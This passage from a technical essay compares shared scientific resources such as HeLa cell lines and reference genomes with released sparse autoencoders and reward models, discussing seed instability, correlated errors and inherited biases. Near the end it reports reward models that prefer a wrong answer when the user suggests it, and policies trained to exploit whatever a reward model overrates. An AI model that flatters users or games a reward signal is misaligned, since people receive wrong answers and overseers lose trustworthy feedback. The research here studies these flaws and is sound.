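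Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that firms hold back some early results, but for public research they favour "floodlights", resources such as the Human Genome Project that cover every option. A map of all genes doesn't make any single gene look like the safe choice. By the same reasoning, a partial resource probably narrows a field most when it covers a fairly good option and leaves out the alternatives.

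### The wrong cells

Cell lines also provide the best-known case of a shared error. HeLa cells come from Henrietta Lacks, who died of cervical cancer in 1951. They grow so vigorously that a few stray cells can take over another culture. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa had contaminated dozens of the cell lines widely used in the 1970s. Furman and Stern note that this cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

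A laboratory might think it was studying a liver tumour when its culture had been contaminated with HeLa cells, which came from one woman's cervical cancer. Worse, a team might get the same result in four cell lines and conclude that it applied to four kinds of tumour, when all four lines were HeLa.

Researchers kept publishing work on misidentified cell lines after the problem was exposed. In *The ghosts of HeLa* (2017), Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman searched the literature for cell lines already known to be misidentified. They found 32,755 articles that reported research on the wrong cells and estimated that about half a million other papers had cited them. Some four decades after Nelson-Rees's work, the number of new articles of this kind wasn't falling.

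Not all articles that used the wrong cells reach wrong conclusions. Some experiments work in almost any human cell, so the label hardly matters. But a claim about liver tumours loses its support if the cells came from a cervix. Horbach and Halffman meant their total as a conservative estimate of the articles with the wrong cells, but it doesn't separate these two cases.

Old errors persist because a warning about a mislabeled cell line appears in one article, while the wrong name stays on the tubes and in thousands of earlier papers. A new student looking for a suitable cell line is more likely to find those papers than the warning.

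Datasets can also stay in use after they are withdrawn. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine learning dataset that was taken offline in June 2019 after reports of privacy violations. In 2020, people could still download copies and were using them in publications. Koch and colleagues found two withdrawn collections among the eight leading datasets in face recognition. Privacy violations are a different problem from wrong labels, but it would also be hard to get a correction to everyone who already has a copy of a dataset.

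A central library can prevent some errors of this kind. ATCC tests cells when they arrive and again at intervals, whereas a laboratory that sends cells to a colleague often lacks the equipment or the incentive to test them. But a mistake in the library's own stock would reach far more people than a mistake in one laboratory's freezer.

Users who know the subject well can also protect themselves from a resource's errors. In a working paper, the economist Matteo Tranchero studied how companies responded to genome-wide association studies, which scan the DNA of many people for variants linked to a disease. The studies stimulated investment, but about a third of it went to links that turned out to be false. Companies with expertise in the area invested less often than those without it and were less likely to pursue the false links.

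### How shared errors add up

Suppose that any one artifact has a 20% chance of misleading the people who use it. If five papers use five independent artifacts, the chance that all of them are misled is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same artifact, the chance is 0.2, which is 625 times as high.

Sharing an artifact changes how errors are distributed across papers, but on average one paper in five is misled either way. With separate artifacts, the misled paper will usually disagree with the other four, and somebody may investigate. With a shared artifact, the five papers are either all right or all wrong, so they agree even when they are wrong.

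A field can go wrong when most of its papers are misled, even if some are not. If five independent artifacts each have a 20% chance of misleading the papers that use them, the chance that at least three do so is about 5.8%. A single shared artifact would need an error rate that low to protect the field as well. That is a realistic aim if its makers put the effort of five teams into checking it, as a good library does with its cells. If they take no more care than anyone else would, the field saves money, but most of its papers are more likely to be misled than with five independent artifacts.

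Most studies are somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent. They may use different SAEs for the same language model, say, or different cell lines from the same supplier. If each study's error has the same variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of n studies is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For independent studies it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies:

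n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten studies whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Number of studies | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent studies can't exceed 1/r, however many studies people add. Even if the correlation r is only 0.2, a hundred studies carry slightly less information than five independent ones. The formula assumes every pair of studies is equally correlated, which won't be exactly true of real studies, and in practice nobody knows r. A field may learn that r was high only when somebody tries a different artifact. For example, surprising results from training Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open language models, failed to appear in other models.

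Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured this kind of clustering in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), which concerns people who face several automated decisions, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Their measure divides the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the example of the five papers, that ratio would be 625.

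On standard benchmarks, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than independent systems would. Results for systems built from the same pre-trained model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. This fits the evidence from ImageNet, where fine-tuning removed some inherited biases and left others. The study used benchmarks rather than deployed products, so it doesn't show how often real applicants are rejected everywhere they apply.

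A second artifact is also worth making because it can add independent evidence. If ten studies depend entirely on one artifact and readers count them as one, a single study on an independent artifact raises the effective number of studies from 1 to 2.

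## Which of these lessons apply to released sparse autoencoders?

The lessons about hidden choices apply almost unchanged to released sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because users inherit the choice of training text, dictionary size and other settings. The lessons about correcting errors apply only in part. Geneticists could check GRCh38 against human DNA, but two SAEs trained on the same language model often have different dictionaries, and it isn't clear that either one is wrong. An SAE is easier to replace than a reference genome, although papers and websites already refer to latents in released SAEs by number.

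### What an SAE computes

Let x be a language model's activations for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An SAE converts x into a much longer list f, with one number per latent, and then tries to rebuild x from f. McDougall and colleagues write this as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the b terms are constant offsets. The function σ sets most of the numbers in f to zero. In Google's SAEs, each latent has its own learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a value of 0.8 passes through unchanged and a value of 0.05 becomes 0.

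In its basic form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the penalty for each one. Activating another latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, so a concept that barely changes the activations may not get a latent, even if it matters to the model's answer. Gemma Scope 2 uses a variant that penalises the squared distance from a target number of active latents. TopK SAEs, which appear in many of the experiments below, have no sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest values. None of these methods has a term for whether a latent matches a concept.

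### What Google decided in advance

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 2,000 SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models. Training them took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Gemma Scope 2 largely keeps the same training method for Gemma 3. Its users inherit at least these choices:

| Choice | What Google fixed | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
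| Text | Text like Gemma 3's own training data. For chat models, Gemma's answers to prompts from two public collections | Concepts that are rare in that text |
| Site | Three places in each layer | A concept spread over several layers |
| Layer | A full range of SAEs at four layers, fewer at the others | Fine detail at the other layers |
| Width | About 16,000 to 1 million latents | Narrow dictionaries miss concepts, and wide ones split them up |
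| Sparsity | Targets of 10 to 150 active latents per token | Weak signals, when the target is low |
| Frequency | No latent active on more than 10% of tokens | Properties that much of the text shares |
| Special tokens | Left out of the scores | Errors at the start of a text |
| Seeds | Extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity in some sets | Whether a latent in any other file is an accident of one run |

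The four well-covered layers may attract too much research, which would be a mild version of the streetlight effect. McDougall and colleagues recommend the sets of autoencoders at these layers for everything except full circuit analysis, which traces a computation through many layers. That is sensible advice for a beginner, but if most people follow it, findings will accumulate at those four layers whether or not the interesting computation happens there.

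Gaps in the training text are hard to notice because McDougall and colleagues mostly evaluate the SAEs on the same kind of text. A concept missing from both the training and evaluation text barely affects the score, much as DNA missing from a reference genome doesn't appear in a list of variants.

The limit on frequency is more debatable. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for very active latents, and an aggressive version removed every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that frequently active latents were slightly harder to describe, so the dictionary is probably more readable without them. But some properties of text are common. If a fifth of the text were computer code, no single latent could be active on all of it, so the SAE would have to divide "this is code" among narrower latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

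Special tokens mark the start and end of a text or fill unused space. Lieberum and colleagues left them out of both training and the scores, and Gemma Scope 2 probably does the same. Some language models have their largest activations at the start marker, so a user who averages a latent's activity over a whole prompt could get a result that mostly reflects a token the SAE was never trained on.

Google's SAE release avoids one problem with ImageNet weights. The SAEs need inputs on a particular scale, but Google built the scaling into the released weights, so users don't have to look up the right numbers.

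Because the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality, McDougall and colleagues report several partial ones. These include the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. They also test whether a language model can write a description of a latent that predicts where it will be active. An SAE could do well on all three measures and still divide up the activations differently from another SAE.

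### Comparing two seeds

To compare two SAEs, researchers usually look at the directions of their latents. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose that two runs of the same recipe, A and B, start from different seeds and each learn three latents. Their cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
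| A2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Of the six ways to pair the latents one to one, matching A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives the highest total, 2.20. Swapping the partners of A2 and A3 gives 2.00, and the other four pairings give at most 1.00. Under a common rule, two latents are the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. Only A1 and B1 meet this threshold, so the two runs share one latent in three.

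That may be too pessimistic. A2 is nearly as close to B3 as to B2, and A3 is also fairly close to both. Perhaps both runs found roughly the same plane and placed their latents differently within it. For example, if one run had latents at 0° and 120° in a plane and the other had them at 60° and 180°, no cosine between the runs would be higher than 0.5, yet each pair would span the same plane.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model, shared only 30% of their latents. Different seeds also led to different latents in other layers, in two other language models and with a second dataset. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older design that penalises the total size of the latents' activations,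 even at the same sparsity.

The percentage of latents shared between runs varies a lot with the model and the counting rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared only decoder directions and report that, on average, 75% of latents from one GPT-2 run had a close match in another. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that under 2% of latents were shared in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They counted only one-to-one pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both matched. A percentage of shared latents therefore means little unless the paper states its counting rule.

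### Is there a true dictionary?

A genome assembly is meant to match a real DNA sequence, and an SAE is meant to reconstruct a language model's activations. Anyone with the model can measure those activations again and check how well the SAE reconstructs them, but different dictionaries of features may reconstruct them about equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much two SAE training runs have in common. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each, and changed only the initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a close match. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the runs, about 10% had one in at most 5%, and the remaining 38% fell in between.

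Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less than half as often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. So a user who picks a frequently active latent with a meaning beyond spelling or punctuation has a better than average chance of finding it again in another run.

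Unstable latents pointed in different directions from run to run, but they covered much the same region of activation space, so they weren't random. To test whether this could happen even when a true dictionary exists, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the runs had still learned something real about the plane.

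In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the paper's measure, it takes up 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Knowing that an unstable latent lies in this region therefore narrows down the latent's direction only a little. Gerasimov and colleagues also point out that their artificial example demonstrates a possible cause and doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

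Changing an SAE's width can also change the units it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of indivisible concepts. They used *stitching*, which combines latents from SAEs of different sizes, to show that the dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained *meta-SAEs*, which are SAEs that break down the decoder directions of another SAE, and found that many latents from a large SAE were combinations of latents from a smaller one. As an invented example, a latent for Swiss cheese might decompose into "Switzerland" and "cheese".

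Laboratories would not accept a reference genome whose genes split in two when analyzed with more computing power, but the similar splitting of features in larger SAEs may be harmless. A wide dictionary can be better for finding a particular product name, and a narrow one for telling whether a text is about food. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task or looking for a different method of finding basic units.

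There is still some reason to think SAEs detect structure in the language model itself. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, so the high recurrence in the real GPT-2 isn't just a product of the training method. But recurrence can't prove that a latent is one of the model's own units. All 96 SAEs used the same training recipe and could share its errors, just as the replicas of a proton fit all rely on the Standard Model. For instance, if every run penalises frequent latents, none of them will contain a latent for a very common concept.

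The best available target for a correction may therefore be the latents that recur across many training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After some further training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations about as well. It resembles the consensus genome that Ballouz, Dobin and Gillis proposed, whereas a normal SAE release is more like GRCh38, which contains stretches from single donors.

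### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced part of the seed problem to a few enormous values that many language models produce internally. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose the target is (12, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 12 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 10, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second components cancel. Both solutions use fewer than 64 latents, a typical limit, so training doesn't favor either, and different seeds produce different combinations.

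This affects the latents that researchers are most likely to study. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the language model's predictions became when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Over the whole dictionary, however, more important latents were slightly more reproducible, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more. The pattern reverses only at the very top of the ranking.

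Penalizing the total size of the latents' activations should help, because the single latent above needs a total of 12, compared with 20 for the pair. With such a penalty, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another GPT-2 run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. For *gated* SAEs, which determine separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, the share rose from 11% to 98%.

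If the simple explanation were complete, the penalty should have replaced many partly aligned latents with one that pointed straight along the dominant direction. Instead, the number of partly aligned latents in TopK SAEs rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, although they became much more reproducible. Removing the dominant direction before training also made the top latents recur, but the share of all latents in a dictionary that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is so unreliable in some models, but not most of the other differences between seeds.

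They also make reconstruction scores look better than they should. If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

reported error ≈ (1 − w) × error in everything else.

Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Among published suites, the error outside that direction was typically about 2.1 times the overall error for Gemma Scope 2, and 1.02 to 1.05 times for the 2024 Gemma Scope and two other suites. For Qwen-Scope it was 99 times. The Qwen Team had removed extreme activations before training but didn't specify the cutoff. When Delisle and Tan removed roughly the most extreme 0.8%, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The published SAEs are therefore probably fine on the data they were intended for, but an outsider had to guess how to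 prepare it, much like users of ImageNet weights who didn't know the colour order.

Users can avoid the unreliable latents without retraining the SAE by calculating the dominant direction and leaving latents partly aligned with it out of the ranking. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of active latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then recurred across seeds. Like a patch to the reference genome, this filter corrects the result without renumbering anything.

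Delisle and Tan also tested the new ranking by using five of its latents to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to between 4% and 32% in three affected models. It stayed at about 64% in Gemma 2 2B, where important latents were already reproducible. The correction therefore helps, but a reproducible latent isn't necessarily good for controlling a model's output.

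### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, because the encoder determines when each one is active. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether this matters in practice. Using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision networks, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. Li removed one latent's contribution, separately removed that of its best match in another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the change from removing the first latent.

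| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions, so even 12% is far above chance. But pairs with closely matched directions could still fail. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 of the 2,560 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, and 208 of those failed.

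Li also found a cheaper check, which compares what the two latents add to the activations at their own layer. The relative error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their directions, ρ measures how well their activity agrees across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1 and both c and ρ at 0.9, the error is 0.38, above Li's limit of 0.25. Two fairly good agreements can therefore add up to a poor match. This check gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li devised it after seeing the first results, but it also did well on new pictures and on a second sample of latents. The pass rates themselves may be quite different for language models.

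### More data and smaller dictionaries

If SAEs disagreed only because they had seen too little text, large releases would solve the problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on little data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of latents that had a strict match in the larger run, for two SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a close relative of TopK, and ReLU is the older design with a penalty on activation size.

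| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, but most latents still had no strict match. A laboratory that stops training once the reconstruction score levels off could therefore publish a dictionary whose latents are still changing.

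More data helps, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8%. The 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, so a shortage of text probably isn't their main problem. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, with enough data, two runs will find the same latents if certain conditions hold. One condition is that all the best solutions have the same latents, which is much the same as assuming that a true dictionary exists.

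Another option is to accept a smaller dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights in TopK SAEs, which raised the share of strictly matched latents from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE they examined most closely, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived. They suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller size and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might have done as well.

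Adding a surviving latent to the model's activations also changed the model's output text in the expected way more often, in 13.0% of trials compared with 6.3% without the penalty. This comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the smaller dictionary had valid descriptions and entered the trials, whereas all 300 from the ordinary dictionary did.

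### Latent numbers and labels

A latent's number identifies it only within its own file, and its closest match in another file may not mean the same thing. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, the best match for latent 411 in the small run was latent 2629 in the large one. The automatic label for 411 mentions medical topics, particularly cancer, while the label for 2629 mentions mathematical expressions and code.

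Converting old latent numbers to a new SAE is harder than converting genome coordinates, because each latent needs its own match, whereas liftover can shift thousands of neighbouring positions by the same amount. If Paulo and Belrose's 30% match rate applied to a retrained SAE, seven in ten references to old latents would have no reliable match. Forcing every latent into a one-to-one pair would hide this by pairing unrelated latents, such as one for "cancer" with one for "code".

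Users also depend on the labels on Neuronpedia. Google's model page sends them there to see what sorts of latents each width and sparsity offers, so labels can influence which file they choose as well as how they interpret it. But a convincing label is weak evidence that a latent would reappear if the SAE were trained with a different seed. SAEs trained on the GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions, although hardly any of their latents recurred.

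Citations of a latent would be more durable if they included its encoder and decoder weights along with the file name and number. Another group could then search a new SAE for the nearest equivalent and use Li's check to see whether it behaves the same way. Makers of SAEs could also publish versions trained from several seeds and report how often each latent recurs across them, much as particle physicists publish an error set with a proton fit. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 allow this on a small scale, but not for most of the files.

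Lock-in is milder than in genetics because SAEs go out of date with the language model they describe. Latent numbers from Gemma 2 don't carry over to Gemma 3, so researchers who switch models have to start again. Lock-in may instead keep researchers on an old language model. An October 2026 paper by Ghosh and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, and two of the tests in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE evaluations, worked only with Gemma models.

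### Do SAEs help with practical tasks?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a practical test of SAEs, in which the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations did better than classifiers that used SAE latents, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Jedryszek and Crook cite a larger study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE-based classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage over good methods that used the raw activations.

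The paper on Gemma Scope 2, which came out later in 2025 and shares several authors with the negative results, is only an indirect reply to them. McDougall and colleagues say that their views have changed over the past year and that they are less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE. They hope instead that people will use the release to trace computations across layers and debug strange behaviour. One open problem they list is finding practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines. Their evaluations cover reconstruction, readability and the tracing of computations, so they do not overturn the earlier result.

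That result counts most against using SAEs to detect something researchers can already define. A linear classifier needs labelled examples, so researchers have to know what to label. When the Qwen Team investigated why its model had switched to Chinese, it could rank the latents without first collecting examples of the fault. Dependence on the seed matters less in this kind of work, because a latent that appears in only one run can still lead researchers to a real fault, if they then confirm the fault without relying on the SAE.

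## Which lessons apply to released reward models?

Most of the lessons about hidden assumptions apply to released reward models, and shared errors can do more damage here than in the older fields. A reward model inherits preferences from the language model it started as, much as a fine-tuned vision network keeps associations from ImageNet. Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, which reveals little about some of its biases. They then train another model to earn high scores from it, which makes the reward model's mistakes more common. Publishing several reward models, as physicists publish sets of proton fits, helps only with mistakes that the models don't share.

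### What the scores mean

Let r(x, a) be a reward model's score for answer a to prompt x. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible.

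The formula contains only differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt changes none of the probabilities, so training doesn't settle where zero is. The scale can vary too, as in this invented example:

| Answer to one prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 |
| B | 1 | 40 |
| C | −1 | 20 |

Both models rank the answers A, B, C, and the 50 doesn't mean that A is any better than the 2 does. Under the formula, a larger gap should at least mean greater confidence, but makers use different training objectives, which lead to very different scales. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared scores for sentences about an occupation that differed only in "he" or "she". The average gap was 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another, which the paper attributes to the scales rather than a vast difference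 in bias.

This matters to anyone who combines reward models. If models 1 and 2 disagreed about a new pair of answers, averaging their raw scores would usually favor the answer model 2 preferred, because its score gaps are larger. Taking the lower of the two scores would nearly always mean using model 1's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the shifting zero point by adding a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

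### Preferences from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of base model affects what the reward model prefers. They had ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 wordings, half of which asked for the worst thing instead.

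The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual achievement, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. For each model and question, the team calculated the median rank of each group of words.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. Among the ten top-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

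The base models already differed in the same way before anyone turned them into reward models. To find the words that best distinguish the two families, the team calculated

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

for each word, where p and q are the probabilities that a Gemma and a Llama model give it as the answer. The first factor keeps words that neither model would say from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

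The ten published reward models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and preference data. One dataset had about 77,000 pairs of answers, and they cut another to between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps to track the gap during training.

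With the 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed open. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma and still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

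The experiment is good evidence that the base model influences a reward model's preferences, since identical preference data should otherwise have led to similar preferences. It doesn't show which model is closer to what people want, because it compared the models only with each other. One-word answers are also a narrow test, and the team didn't train any chat models on the resulting scores.

The result resembles bias transfer in vision, where an association tends to survive if nothing in the new data contradicts it. Few preference pairs are likely to compare love with freedom. Wang and Russakovsky corrected suspected biases in vision by changing the mix of fine-tuning pictures, but Christian and colleagues varied only the source and amount of their data. A few thousand pairs chosen to counter a known bias might work better than 100,000 general ones, but the experiment did not test this.

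### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Developers can compare reward models on RewardBench, a public test of how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,865 prompts. Most have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% on those. The best model at the time, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%.

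Ghazaryan and Dönmez wanted to study strong reward models, because a weak one's failures might only reflect its general weakness. They chose five based on RewardBench standing and adoption. Skywork's older 8-billion-parameter model had 77,305 downloads in the 30 days to 27 July 2026, and ArmoRM, of the same size, had 42,101. Both had led the benchmark or their size class when they came out. INF-ORM-70B had the highest score, 95.0, but only 84 downloads, probably because a model of that size is expensive to run. A high score seems to help adoption most when the model is also cheap to run.

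They then compared 24 models' RewardBench scores with their social biases. In the stereotype tests, a reward model scores two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

| Property | Correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about race | 0.56 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about religion | 0.52 |
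| Avoiding stereotypes about gender | −0.37 (not significant) |
| Size of gender bias in a pronoun test | −0.09 (not significant) |

A developer who picks the benchmark's top model is therefore likely to get one that avoids racial stereotypes, but the ranking gives no useful information about gender bias. Even the correlations between benchmark score and racial and religious bias disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base-model family. Base-model family predicted these biases better than benchmark score did, which fits the findings on Llama and Gemma.

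An overall bias score can also mislead. The popular Skywork model chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, but by the paper's figures this near-neutral score combines about 64% for gender with 40% for religion (from only 78 pairs). ArmoRM had almost no gender bias in the pronoun test but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models in the other test. Prompt wording matters too. Adding an instruction to continue the text switched one model's overall preference from avoiding stereotypes to favouring them.

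The leading reward models are less independent of one another than they appear. INF-ORM-70B was trained on data derived from Skywork's preference data. Skywork had removed 4,957 pairs from its dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. A model trained on those pairs could have scored well on RewardBench partly because its training data included test prompts.

A reward model's benchmark score may not predict how well it does its job. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted results well for *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The scores were less predictive for reinforcement learning, where results could get much worse if the reward model and the model being trained came from different lineages. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top models, higher scores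 on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Vision researchers had a similar problem when they chose frozen networks by their published ImageNet scores.

### Biases that remain in the best models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader, for known faults. An older model favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

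The models also rewarded agreement with the user. The team took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the benchmark leader did so in 31%.

The researchers also tested whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they measured how typical each text was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variance in how the answers ranked. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because text typical of a language model that writes better answers should get higher rewards. Still, if a reward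 model favours its own family's style, that would help explain why a shared lineage matters in training.

Users can correct some of these faults in a downloaded file. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's activations for, say, long answers and for short ones, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

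h_new = h − (p·h)p

Removing the corresponding direction reduced the reward models' biases for length, uncertainty and, in some models, the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a percentage point of its original 70.1%. The method didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the models less likely to favor agreement when the user was right.

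### Training against the reward model

Reward models differ from all the precedents because developers train a language model, called the *policy*, to score as highly as possible on them. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy learns to produce more of it. By contrast, publishing GRCh38 or fits to proton data doesn't change patients' DNA or the protons. The closest precedent is FastGAN, which was trained with the help of an ImageNet network and then got a better FID than the quality of its pictures justified.

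Christian and colleagues give the formula for the policy that reinforcement learning aims at:

new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(βr) / Z

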